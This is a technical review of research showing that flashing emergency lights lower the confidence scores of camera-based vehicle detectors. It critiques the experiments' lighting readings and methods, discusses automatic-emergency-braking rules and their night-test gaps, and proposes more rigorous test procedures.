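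The description of the test also doesn't mention headlights. Headlights would have brightly lit a car parked five metres away, so the drop may be larger than an approaching car's camera would record at that distance.

### The reading of 160,000 lux

The paper gives the ambient light in the brightest video as 160,000 lux, which is almost certainly wrong. Direct sun around noon normally gives about 100,000 lux. Even above the atmosphere, a surface facing the sun receives about 130,000 lux.

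The timing makes the figure even less likely. Ten videos at 15-minute intervals span two and a quarter hours. The last was shot in darkness, at least half an hour after sunset, so the first can't have been shot much earlier than an hour and three-quarters before sunset, when the sun is well past its peak. A reading of 16,000 lux would be plausible then, so someone may have misread the meter's scale or added a zero.

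The "0 lux" reading at the low end of the range must mean a light level too low for the meter to display. With no light at all, the phone could not have recorded the car with its emergency lights off, yet the detectors scored the car highly in that condition.

The comparison between a bright scene and a dark one still holds despite both problems. But these readings are not a sound basis for setting a limit, such as a lux value above which emergency lights are harmless.

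### Dusk and dawn

At twilight, unlike at night, the sky is still bright while the road and the near side of a parked vehicle are dark. This range of brightness is difficult to capture in a single frame. Exposing for the sky turns the vehicle into a silhouette, while exposing for the vehicle saturates the sky. Automatic exposure can keep up with the fading light because it responds within seconds. Under a clear sky, ambient light falls from about 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux half an hour later, halving roughly every four minutes.

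In twilight, though, the light changes so quickly that it can differ tenfold between two recordings made 15 minutes apart. At that spacing, only two or three of the ten PaniCar videos can have been recorded in the half hour after sunset. Feldman and colleagues do not analyse them separately, so the experiment provides little information about dusk.

A low sun shining into the lens produces steady flare. If the shaded back of a van has E = 1,000 and the sun adds flare of 500, the contrast drops from 0.50 to 0.22 before any emergency lamp comes on. A lamp that adds another 10 leaves it at 0.22. The detector may well miss the van, but its score for the van should stay low instead of rising and falling with the lamp. An investigator who finds a steady low score in a recording made facing a setting sun should suspect sun flare first.

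The light is also mixed in colour. The low sun is orange, the open sky is blue, and street lamps may be yellow or white. White balance applies one correction to the whole frame, so at least some surfaces keep a tint. The tint probably matters less than lost contrast, since the detector's scores varied widely with every colour in the PaniCar test of lamp colours. But the researchers don't report the ambient light level for that test, so the result may not hold at dusk.

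At dusk, some cars also have no headlights on. *Vehicle Automatic Lower Beam Activation System Test Procedure Development* (Voyzey, Mazzae and colleagues, 2025), a report for NHTSA, explains that UN Regulation 48 requires automatic headlamps to switch on within two seconds when ambient light is 1,000 lux or below. They must be off at 7,000 lux or above, and in between the manufacturer chooses. The US lighting standard sets no performance requirements for these systems, and not every car there has one.

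Voyzey and colleagues tested the automatic headlights of five cars from model year 2022, including a Tesla Model Y, by dimming a lamp over each car's light sensor. The light levels at which the headlights switched, and the delays before they did, varied, although most met the UN limits. A car that meets these limits has its headlights on before sunset on a clear day. The risk is mainly with cars whose drivers must remember to turn the headlights on. Daytime running lamps and a lit instrument panel can make these drivers think their headlights are already on.

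Detectors may also be trained on too few images of dusk and dawn. Feldman and colleagues sorted the images in BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images from Berkeley, by average brightness. They counted images below 60 on the 0–255 scale as night and the rest as day. This method has no category for twilight, so a sunset scene is counted as day or night depending on how much sky is in the picture. A developer who checks a training set this way can't tell whether it contains enough dusk and dawn images.

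The case against twilight rests mostly on optics. The contrast formula puts the effect of a flashing lamp at twilight between its daytime and night-time strength. Low sun and unlit headlights could make particular scenes worse than that, but the PaniCar results don't show that emergency lights disrupt detection more at dusk than at midnight.

### Darkness without flashing lights

A detector can also miss vehicles in the dark when no lights are flashing. The sensor collects so little light that random noise may exceed the difference in brightness between a dark car and the road. A longer exposure reduces the noise but blurs anything that moves across the frame. A distant car may appear as little more than two red tail lights, and a broken-down car with no power has no lights on.

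The high lights-off scores in the PaniCar test don't contradict this. At five metres the Fiesta filled 42 per cent of the frame, and neither the car nor the phone was moving. At 30 metres the same car filled only 0.9 per cent. An automatic braking system has to find vehicles at that distance and beyond while its own car is moving.

Driving datasets allow a wider comparison, because a researcher can run the same detector on day and night images. The difference in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of darkness, though, because the night images come from different roads and traffic. Annotators may also overlook cars that are almost invisible, and the detector isn't penalized for missing cars they didn't label. A confidence threshold chosen on daytime images may also be too strict for night ones. For studying emergency lights, a better baseline is the same parked vehicle by day and by night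 with its lamps off.

Training on more night images would help a detector with ordinary darkness but might not prepare it for a police car at a crash scene. By Feldman and colleagues' brightness test, about 27,500 of the BDD100K images, more than a quarter, show night. But the researchers say the collection has no night images with emergency lights on, so they had to add artificial ones.

### Automatic braking after dark

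Tests of complete cars also show problems in low light. In November 2026, NHTSA cited preliminary model year 2025 results from its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for safety. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the braking systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The coverage gives no failure rates and does not separate the two conditions, so the size of the night-time problem remains unclear.

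NHTSA had known for years that darkness was a weak point. Its 2020 research included pedestrian braking tests in the dark, with and without overhead lighting, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, welcomed the resulting proposal in *Proposed AEB regulation is an important step for safety* (2023) and noted that pedestrian detection would have to work in the dark.

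The final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, followed in May 2024. It requires forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) specifies daylight tests at 2,000 lux or more and dark tests at 0.2 lux or less. Testers run the dark tests separately with low beams and high beams.

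But the tests with another vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. The rule does require that automatic braking for other vehicles work under all the conditions it lists, including darkness. It sets no pass-or-fail test for this in the dark, so a car can pass every vehicle test without having braked for another vehicle at night.

A crash scene differs from the tests in other ways too. In the tests, the vehicle ahead must be in the same lane and face the same direction as the car, whereas a fire engine often stands at an angle to protect the crew. Testers must keep all other vehicles and stationary objects at least 7.4 metres from either side of the car's path, and the lead-vehicle procedure doesn't call for flashing lights. The daylight tests also exclude conditions where the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel.

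The rule requires no test between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that covers nearly all of dusk and dawn and most lit streets. Regulators have good reason to choose the two ends, because test tracks can reproduce those conditions and tests there give clear results. But a car that passes at both ends could still fail in between, for instance when its driver has not switched on the headlights.

### The present state of the rule

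Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency reasoned that the technology has progressed less than expected and that manufacturers might otherwise be unable to certify their cars for sale. The extension is still only a proposal, although Land Line describes it as settled, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

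The carmakers' main objection concerns speed. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the Alliance considers it unrealistic to require cars travelling at up to 100 km/h to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* lists proposed changes to the deadlines, test speed tolerances and checks that a car can detect its own malfunctions, but none that would add a night test with a vehicle ahead. Even if the original deadline survives, anyone who wants to know how a car responds to an ambulance in the dark will have to test it independently.

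### Lighting levels for a test

A test for the PaniCar effect should cover the range of light levels that the American rule leaves out, including both ends of that range. Six levels are enough for a first series of tests. The values for twilight and street lighting are typical, so a tester should record the actual light level each time.

| Ambient light | Typical scene | Approaching car's headlights |
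|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lux or less | Unlit road at night | Off, low beam and high beam |
| About 3 lux | Late dusk or early dawn | Off and low beam |
| 10–20 lux | Street with lighting | Low beam |
| About 400 lux | Sunset or sunrise, clear sky | Off and low beam |
| About 1,000 lux | Shortly before sunset, or heavy cloud | Off and low beam |
| 2,000 lux or more | Daylight | Off |

At each level, the tester records the same vehicle with its emergency lights off and on. The recordings at 0.2 lux without headlights show the effect of the emergency lights alone and allow a rough comparison with the PaniCar videos, though they don't represent normal driving. The tester also needs separate recordings at dusk or dawn to test the effect of low sun, with the camera facing toward the sun and then away from it.

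The tester has to measure ambient light with the emergency lights and the headlights off. A blue all-round lamp at the UN night-time limit of 700 candela adds 28 lux at five metres. If the meter picks up that light, the tester will record an unlit road as a well-lit street.

If a tester records separate series with the emergency lights off and on during twilight, the ambient light will differ between them unless the tester matches it closely. It is easier to leave the camera running and switch the emergency lights on or off every 30 seconds. Ambient light changes by less than 10 per cent in that time, so the tester can compare each lights-on stretch with an adjacent lights-off stretch in almost the same light.

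## Measuring the detector's response to a flashing light

The basic test uses one parked vehicle and one stationary camera. A tester films the vehicle with its emergency lights off, then switches them on and keeps filming. The tester runs the detector on every frame and plots the confidence score against time. This plot, the confidence trace, shows how steady the score was before the lights came on and how far it fell afterwards.

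### The Tesla film

For the main PaniCar test, Feldman and colleagues used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with a set of red and blue lights. The video lasts 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first 15 and on for the rest. At 36 frames a second, that gives about 540 frames in each condition.

With the lights off, the detectors scored the Civic steadily above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4. The researchers say RetinaNet behaved similarly, but they put its trace in an appendix and give no number for it. The YOLOv9 result matters most for current systems because it comes from a 2024 detector, while the other three date from 2015 to 2017.

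Detection programs usually hide boxes with very low scores, so a tester who repeats this measurement should set the cut-off close to zero before running the detector. A frame with no box counts as a score of zero, because leaving such frames out would remove the worst failures from the trace.

The tester must also check that each score belongs to the right vehicle. Because the vehicle is parked, the tester can draw its true box once and accept only detections that overlap it well. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with 0.5 as a common minimum. Two boxes of 100 units each that share 70 units have a value of 70/130, or 0.54, and would just pass. Without this check, a box around another parked car could fill a gap in the trace. Some detectors may switch from "car" to "truck" when the lights come on, so the tester should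 decide in advance whether that counts as a miss.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 540 frames provide less evidence than 540 independent images would. If the red-and-blue lamps flashed about 1.3 times a second, like the blue lamp in the same research, the half of the film with the lamps on contains about 20 flashes, all from one set of lamps on one car. A second film shot on another night would provide more evidence than another thousand frames of the first.

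Every film in the paper that shows the emergency lights both off and on starts with them off, so anything else that changed halfway through, such as the camera's focus or a passing car's headlights, would look like an effect of the emergency lights. Switching them on and off several times in one recording makes this mistake much less likely.

### Seven car cameras and a phone

The result from one camera could be due to an unusually poor lens, so Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with all seven driver assistance products and a Samsung Galaxy S22 Ultra phone. Each recorded a car with a blue lamp for 60 seconds, with the lamp off for half that time and on for the other half. The cameras recorded at 24 to 60 frames a second and at resolutions from 720p to 1440p.

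The team ran all four detectors on the films but reports this test only for SSD. Its scores fluctuated with the lamp on and dropped below 0.4 with both the driver assistance cameras and the phone. Because the effect appeared with so many cameras, a fault in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

Scores with the lamp off were less steady than in the Tesla film. The researchers write that scores fluctuated less with the lamp off in "most" of the recordings, which implies at least one exception, and that the lamp-off fluctuation varied by camera. If SSD's scores already fluctuate on a camera's ordinary footage, a low score with the lamp on may have nothing to do with the lamp. A tester should therefore compare each camera's scores with the lamp on and off, and report the drop, not just the lowest score.

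The test can't rank the cameras either, because each product was used in a separate recording and the 2025 paper does not say whether they all filmed the same car. In the 2024 version, quoted in The Autopian's *Flashing Lights Can Also Cause Cars To Have ‘Digital Epileptic Seizures’*, the five dashboard cameras and the phone filmed a grey Ford Fiesta. The recordings from the Tesla and "manufacturer C" came later, perhaps on another day and in different light.

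### Finding the lamp's rhythm in the scores

In the on-off comparison, scores fell after the lamp came on. To check whether the lamp was responsible, Feldman and colleagues looked for its flash frequency in the confidence trace. They filmed the blue lamp for 60 seconds with the AZDOME dashboard camera, again with the lamp off for half the time and on for the other half, and calculated a Fourier transform of the trace for each half.

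A Fourier transform measures how strongly a series of numbers rises and falls at each possible frequency. For a trace of N frames recorded at r frames a second, the strength at frequency f is:

A(f) = (2/N) × | Σ (cₙ − c̄) × e^(−2πi f n/r) |

Here cₙ is the score in frame n and c̄ is the average score. The exponential term represents a sine wave and a cosine wave that repeat f times a second. The formula multiplies the trace by these waves frame by frame and adds up the products. If the score rises and falls at that frequency, the products reinforce each other and A(f) is large; otherwise, positive and negative products mostly cancel. The team used the fast Fourier transform, which does this efficiently for many frequencies at once.

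The AZDOME records 24 frames a second, so each 30-second half of the film has 720 frames. A recording of that length can separate frequencies 1/30 hertz apart, and the highest frequency it can measure is half the frame rate, or 12 hertz. That gives 360 frequencies at which a peak might appear.

The traces of all four detectors had a peak around 1.3 hertz only when the lamp was on. The team then pointed a photodiode at the lamp in a laboratory and recorded its light for 60 seconds, again with the lamp off for half the time and on for the other half. The photodiode's signal also had a peak at about 1.3 hertz only when the lamp was on.

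This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the lamp causes the score to change. A refocusing camera or a change in the weather could lower a score halfway through a film, but neither would lower and restore it every 0.77 seconds for half a minute. The photodiode measurement also used no camera or detector, so an error in either couldn't have affected both results.

A coincidence is possible but unlikely. Three of the 360 frequencies round to 1.3 hertz, so if every frequency were equally likely, a trace unrelated to the lamp would have its highest peak there about once in 120 times. Slow drifts make a peak at low frequencies somewhat more likely than that. The four detectors also analysed the same film, so their results are not independent.

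The peak doesn't show how the lamp's light lowers the score, because reflections from the paint, flare in the lens and the camera's exposure adjustments would all follow the lamp's rhythm. Its height is also a poor measure of how far the score falls. Suppose a detector normally scores a car 0.95. A drop of 0.50 for a tenth of every flash cycle gives a peak about 0.10 high, and so does a drop of 0.15 for half of every cycle. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car once per flash in the first case but never in the second.

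The researchers conclude that the frequency of the flash pattern determines how the score changes over time, but their frequency results all centre on 1.3 hertz. A much better test would be to change the flash rate and check whether the peak moves with it. If the lamp flashed twice a second and the peak moved to 2 hertz, there would be hardly any other explanation. The team recorded 14 flash patterns for another experiment, so it may already have the footage needed for this test, but the paper gives no frequency analysis of those recordings.

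A tester can also record the photodiode and the camera at the same time, on a shared clock. PaniCar took its photodiode readings in a separate session, so they match the trace in frequency but can't show whether the score falls when the lamp is brightest. With a shared clock, the tester can cut the trace into single flash cycles, then align and average them. If the score is lowest while the lamp is lit, the added light is the likely cause, but if it is lowest a few frames later, the camera's automatic adjustments are worth investigating.

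### Detection loss at every threshold

For a product with a fixed threshold, the useful figure is how often the score falls below it. Feldman and colleagues mounted first the blue lamp and then the red-and-blue set on a car's roof, and used the AZDOME to film each of the lights' seven flash patterns for 30 seconds. For every threshold between 0 and 1, they calculated the share of frames in which each detector still found the car. The remaining share is the detection loss.

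Plotting the loss against the threshold gives a curve that never falls as the threshold rises. A manufacturer can read off the loss at its own threshold without repeating the experiment. The curve also shows differences that an average score hides. A detector that scores every frame 0.7 and one that alternates between 0.95 and 0.45 have the same average but very different curves.

With the blue lamp, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90 per cent of frames at a threshold of 0.9. In a 30-second film at 24 frames a second, that leaves about 72 frames scoring under 0.9. With the red-and-blue set, 20 per cent of its scores were below 0.4, or about 144 frames (six seconds) in a film of the same length.

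The frequency test and the blue lamp test both used Faster R-CNN and the AZDOME, so the rhythm showed up clearly in a set-up where the lamp did little harm to detection. The two results are also consistent if the lamp ran the same pattern in both tests. At 1.3 flashes a second, the camera records about 18 frames per cycle, and a tenth of these is roughly two frames, which is what a short dip at every flash would produce.

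The two percentages may describe one pattern per lamp or all seven together, because Feldman and colleagues recorded 14 films but attribute the results to "the two videos". Their project page states that patterns differed in their effect and that some degraded detection significantly, but it doesn't identify which. A tester should run every pattern the vehicle's crew can select and report each separately.

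The curves also show only misses, because every film had a car in view, and choosing a threshold requires measuring false alarms too. To do that, a tester has to film the same road with the lamp flashing and no vehicle present, then count the vehicles the detector reports. The lamp can be mounted on a tripod for this test.

### Two lamps and three colours

The two lamp sets gave very different results, possibly because of their colour. However, in the team's separate colour test, blue, yellow and red lamps all widened the range of Faster R-CNN's scores, and the researchers concluded that colour has no effect. Both results can be true because the experiments differed in several ways.

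Besides differing in colour, the lamp sets are different products from different shops, and Feldman and colleagues report neither their brightness nor the length of their flashes. The cited shop lists the blue one as a rotating magnetic light. A sweeping beam, real or imitated, may light the scene more briefly than a set with several flashing heads. The red-and-blue set could therefore be worse for detection because it is brighter or lit more of the time, rather than because of its colours.

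The two tests also measured different things. The colour test used the range of scores, a crude measure that doesn't show how often each score occurs. In two invented films of 720 frames, for example, the detector scores the car either 0.95 or 0.30. The range is 0.65 in both, regardless of how many frames get each score.

| Measure | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that score 0.30 | 2 | 144 |
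| Range of scores | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average score | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Detection loss at threshold 0.5 | 0.3% | 20% |

The two films have the same range, but a car would miss the vehicle in one frame out of 360 in film A and one out of five in film B. Blue, yellow and red lamps could all produce a wide range and still differ greatly in detection loss.

Blue lamps had different effects in two tests, which suggests that the measure or the camera matters more than the colour. In the colour test, filmed with the phone from five metres, the blue lamp gave a much wider range than no lamp. In the detection-loss test, filmed with the AZDOME, the blue lamp hardly reduced detection.

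The colour test used one colour at a time, while the red-and-blue set shows two, and the effect of combining them is untested. If the two alternate, the car may rarely be free of added light, and the camera's colour correction would have to follow a changing tint. To measure the effect, a tester needs a lamp that can produce all the colours from the same housing, with the same flash pattern. The tester sets each colour to the same brightness as measured by the camera, films red, blue and the alternating pair, and compares the detection-loss curves. Until then, the safest reading is that all three colours can disturb a detector, but nobody has shown that they are equally harmful.

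### Car colour, angle and distance

Feldman and colleagues used the phone again for the remaining tests. To check car colour, they filmed a white and a silver Toyota RAV4, a yellow Fiat Panda and a red Peugeot 207, each in the dark from five metres with the lights flashing. Faster R-CNN's trace had a peak at about 1.3 hertz for all four, so the effect is not limited to the Civic or the Fiesta. Only the two RAV4s allow colour to be compared separately from model, and a peak in frequency can't show whether the detector lost the white car more often than the silver one. They did not test a black or dark blue car, which would be the hardest to see at night.

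The angle test used the grey Fiesta, filmed from five metres at 90, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees from its front. Confidence scores tended to range more widely with the lights on at every angle except 225 degrees, where confidence was at or near its highest. The researchers conclude that the effect occurs at all the angles they tried.

The good result at 225 degrees is odd. A car is nearly symmetrical, and the views at 135 and 225 degrees are mirror images, so the detector should have scored them about the same. Something other than the angle probably differed, such as the background, a street lamp or the position of the emergency lamp on the roof. The researchers don't comment on the difference. A tester can check the set-up by comparing mirrored views, because a large gap between their scores means that both the scene and the vehicle are affecting the score.

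In the distance test, the phone filmed the Fiesta from 3 to 30 metres, with the lights off for 30 seconds and on for 30 seconds at each distance. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the highest speed from which a car could stop within each distance if it braked at 8 metres per second squared with no delay.

| Distance | Share of the frame filled by the car | Highest speed to stop in time |
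|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 74% | 25 km/h |
| 5 m | 42% | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 7% | 46 km/h |
| 20 m | 1.9% | 64 km/h |
| 30 m | 0.9% | 79 km/h |

The average score was highest at 10 metres and lower at shorter and longer distances. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car. The team attributes this to saturation at close range. At long range, it says the lights keep the car from being visible in the picture.

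The second explanation needs support from the lights-off scores. At 30 metres the car fills less than a hundredth of the frame, and small objects are harder to detect in any light. The researchers also plotted scores with the lights off, but they discuss only the combined shape of the curve. The lamp's effect is the difference between the lights-on and lights-off scores at each distance. At 30 metres, scores of 0.5 with the lights off and 0.4 with them on would mean that most of the problem is the car's small size in the frame, while scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would mean that most of it is the lamp.

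To stop in time, a car travelling faster than 79 km/h has to detect the vehicle from farther away than the longest distance in this test. At five metres, where the team did most of its follow-up work, even a car at town speed could no longer stop. Short distances are convenient because a missed detection can't be blamed on distance, but testing for motorway crashes requires films from 50 to 150 metres.

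### How far the experiments can be trusted

Together, the tests are good evidence that flashing lights can raise and lower the scores of common detectors. They don't show how often this happens with a real emergency vehicle. Feldman and colleagues used lamps from Amazon and AliExpress on ordinary cars, whereas a fire engine may have a dozen lamps, reflective stripes and a shape that was rare in the detectors' training data. The paper gives no brightness measurements, so the lamps could be brighter or dimmer than those on a police car.

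The team ran its detectors on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles, mainly to evaluate a correction. In their original form, the detectors' average scores were 0.63 for Faster R-CNN, 0.50 for YOLOv3 and 0.49 for SSD. These scores are low, but nobody filmed the same vehicles with the lights off, so rain, distance or poor video quality could explain part of the shortfall.

The public detectors may also respond differently from those in cars. They were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, while a carmaker would train on road footage, possibly including thousands of crash scenes. Ben-Gurion University's repost of the WIRED article raises the possibility that most commercial systems are already hardened against flashing lights. But a small network built to run on a car's computer may be less robust than a large public one. Even the Tesla pictures may differ from what the car's software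 receives, because saved video is normally compressed and an onboard detector can use less processed images.

Some of the paper's gaps would have been easy to fix. It doesn't give the distance or ambient light for the Tesla test. The team used YOLOv9 in some experiments and YOLOv3 in others, but the text and the figure caption give different versions for the detection-loss test. The paper also reports only one recording for each condition.

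Repeating the test would take little effort and make the evidence much stronger. Suppose a tester makes five recordings with the lights on and five with them off, in random order, and sets up the vehicle and camera afresh each time. If the lights had no effect, the chance that the five lights-on recordings would have the five lowest average scores is 1 in 252. That result would be stronger evidence than any number of frames from a single recording. The tester should also report the average score, the detection loss at several thresholds and the score that 95 per cent of frames exceed, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual frame.

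Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the larger limits. Besides their disclaimer about the Tesla crashes, they note that working without the car industry left them free to publish but without the crash footage or internal records. They ask manufacturers to repeat the tests on their own systems.

### What regulators, Tesla and other researchers said

The team sent its findings to NHTSA, Tesla, "manufacturer C" and the makers of the five dashboard cameras. NHTSA's reply about systems that had not responded appropriately is identical to the statement its spokesperson Lucia Sanchez gave WIRED. It looks like a prepared position and contains no judgement of the experiments.

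Tesla thanked the researchers but replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Feldman and colleagues had described both an attacker who sets up flashing lights on purpose and an ordinary police car parked at a crash. Tesla's reply addressed only the first case and did not say whether its software stops detecting vehicles in the second. The paper records no reply from the other manufacturers, and neither Tesla nor the dashboard camera makers answered WIRED.

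Outside experts commented on the 2024 version of the research, before the team had added the Tesla camera. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told WIRED that the research appeared "sound" and compared the effect to a person being temporarily blinded by emergency lights. The comparison is only partly apt because a dazzled eye takes time to recover, while a camera sensor starts afresh with each frame, so a detector can detect the car again between two flashes.

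Bryan Reimer of the MIT AgeLab, who studies vehicle automation, argued that carmakers need "repeatable, robust validation" to find such blind spots, and worried that some were developing technology faster than they could test it. David Doria, an engineering director at the car parts supplier Magna, told Automotive News, in a comment quoted by The Autopian, that automated systems were still far from handling these situations as well as a human. His claim goes beyond the experiments, which had no human comparison and no complete driving system. Ben Nassi was more careful about his own work and told WIRED, "I do not know even if this is still a vulnerability."

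### Replications and newer detectors

The University of California, Irvine, still lists the paper by Feldman and colleagues as a preprint, a version released before independent reviewers have approved it. No other group appears to have published a repeat of the on-off test with emergency lights. Fernandes, a qualified outsider, gave a favourable opinion, but it can't replace independent review or a repeat of the test.

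In the closest later experiment, *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately attacked eight high dynamic range (HDR) camera platforms by aiming a pulsing light at them. These cameras take several pictures with different exposure times in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. If a pulse reaches some of these exposures and misses others, they no longer match, and the merged picture can come out too dark or too bright.

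The effect on some cameras was severe. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were extremely dark compared with those recorded under a steady light. A Wyze security camera switched to its low-visibility response in all ten trials. It never did so under a steady light or a light that flashed at random frequencies.

That second control is a good addition to the PaniCar procedure. Testing with a steady lamp shows how much the extra light alone lowers the score, and testing with a randomly flashing one shows whether the rhythm matters. If emergency lights lower the score no more than a steady lamp of the same brightness, the flashing only makes the problem come and go. If they lower it more, the tester should look at how the camera handles rapid changes.

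Domeke and colleagues also tested a real driver assistance device, the comma 3X, which runs the open-source program OpenPilot, while it was stationary outdoors. Under the pulsing light, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23 per cent of the device's frames, and the display showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that appeared in the control trials. The researchers don't attribute this to any particular part of the software, and the missing paths don't establish that the device failed to detect an obstacle. Still, this test is closer to a working product than the PaniCar films are, because the device processed its own pictures.

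These results do not replicate PaniCar. The attackers pointed their light at the camera and chose its pulse rate, while an emergency lamp that flashes once or twice a second will usually stay on or off for all the exposures that make up one frame. Strobes and dimmed LEDs pulse much faster and could cause the mismatch by accident. In simulations, Domeke and colleagues found the attack strongest in low light, at short distances and with the light aimed almost straight at the lens. The findings on low light and distance agree with the PaniCar tests in darkness and at three metres.

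Research on newer detectors has so far dealt with night driving in general. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors, including YOLO11m and the transformer-based DETR, on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured mean average precision, a standard score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are false. The score fell by up to 62.9 per cent at night. DETR kept the smallest share of its clear-weather accuracy across all the conditions.

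*Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also reports lower scores at night, though the losses are smaller. YOLOv11 trained on daytime images scored 59.2 per cent by day and 49.8 per cent at night. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based relative of DETR, scored higher by day, at 63.85 per cent, but fell below 43 per cent at night. A newer design therefore does not guarantee good performance in the dark, at least without night images in its training.

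Mahin and colleagues also found that the change in conditions worsened detection most for buses and least for cars. PaniCar's on-off films contain only cars, and a fire engine is more like a bus than a car. The finding is a reason to test large vehicles, but it is weak evidence about darkness in particular because the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

Neither of these detector comparisons tested flashing lights, so it is still unknown how detectors from 2025 and 2026 respond to them. Anyone with the original PaniCar recordings could find out without new filming by running a current detector on the same frames and comparing its confidence trace with those of the four older detectors.

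## Why an altered image lowers confidence, and how to separate light from vehicle shape

A detector's confidence score for a fire engine at a night-time crash can fall because the lamps alter the pixels, or because the training images may contain few vehicles of that type or at that angle. A tester needs to know how much each contributes, because more training images of flashing lights won't help a detector that misses the fire engine with its lights off.

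### Training images and road images

Let p(x) be the probability of image x in the training collection and q(x) its probability on the road. Let L(x) be the detector's error on that image, from 0 for a correct result to 1 for a miss. The average errors are:

training error = ∫ L(x) p(x) dx

road error = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx

Training lowers the detector's average error over p, the distribution of training images. Researchers call a difference between p and q, the distribution of images the detector processes in use, a distribution shift. The shift does harm when q includes a meaningful share of images that almost never occur in p, because errors on those images had little effect on the average that training lowered.

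Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows a vehicle with flashing lights in the dark. The detector misses the vehicle in 40 per cent of these images and in 2 per cent of all others, so its average error is 2.004 per cent. Missing the vehicle in every one of the rare images would raise the average to only 2.01 per cent, so a developer watching that figure would not notice the problem. But when a car approaches a crash scene at night, almost all the images it records for several seconds are of this rare kind, and its error over that time is about 40 per cent.

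If a group of images makes up a share s of the collection and the average error is e, the error within the group can be as high as e/s, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 2 per cent and s at 1 in 10,000, e/s is 200, so the average doesn't limit the group's error. A 2 per cent average guarantees an error below 10 per cent within the group only if the group makes up more than a fifth of the collection. Testing on fresh images from the same source doesn't help, because they follow the same distribution, p.

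Some failures occur because the flash erases information, not because the image is unfamiliar to the detector. If a flash saturates a car door and the window above it, different scenes produce the same pixels, and no training can teach a detector to tell those scenes apart. A tester can roughly judge which problem is present by showing the failed frame to a few people as a still picture. If they find the car easily, the information is there and the detector failed to use it.

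### From changed pixels to a low score

The first layer of a typical detector consists of filters. Each one multiplies the pixel values in a small patch by fixed weights and adds the results. A simple edge filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. If a door pixel has a value of 30 and the window pixel beside it has a value of 20, the filter gives 10. Flare followed by tone compression can shrink that result, and saturation reduces it to zero.

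A colour filter might subtract the red value from the blue value. On a grey door with red, green and blue values of 30, 30 and 35, it outputs 5. If a blue lamp raises the blue value to 185, the filter outputs 155, a response that in training may have come mostly from blue signs or clothing.

Later layers combine the edges that earlier layers detect. A unit that responds to wheels needs many short edges arranged in a curve, and its output falls if half of them are missing. Many networks also rescale each layer's output using averages recorded during training, which no longer match the layer's actual output when a flash brightens the whole frame.

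At the end, the network adds up the evidence into a total, z, and converts it into a score. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet use this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The contributions in this table are invented, and a real network has thousands of them without such tidy names.

| Contribution to z | Lamp off | Weak flash | Strong flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Wheels | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
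| Roof outline | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Windows and tail lights | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar blue patch | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total, z | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Score | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The formula flattens out at both ends. A flash that removes 2.5 from the total lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.97 if the total was 6, but from 0.92 to 0.50 if the total was 2.5. A vehicle that starts with a low score therefore needs a much smaller reduction to fall below a threshold.

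### A low score is not a warning

SSD's score of 0.03 for the Honda Civic reflects how well the features match a car, not whether the picture was too strange to judge. An empty stretch of road can get the same score. In SSD and Faster R-CNN, the scores for all classes, including one for background, add up to 1, so a low score for every kind of vehicle usually comes with a high score for background. The rest of the driving software receives the same output whether the road is clear or the detector has failed. An unfamiliar picture can also produce a high score for something that isn't there.

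A separate program could in principle assess the quality of the image. To support research on this, Aher (2026) filmed ten short driving scenes in Michigan for *DRIVE-C* and added 12 kinds of artificial degradation, including glare, low light, overexposure and underexposure, at five strengths. Each of the 610 clips has a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, and the paper includes a baseline network for estimating this value from the frames.

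The estimates correlated poorly with the true values, at 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The network gave clean clips an average estimate of 0.38 and degraded ones 0.28, a gap too small to build a safety function on. It did much better on underexposure, with a correlation of 0.77, and moderately well on glare and flare, at 0.56.

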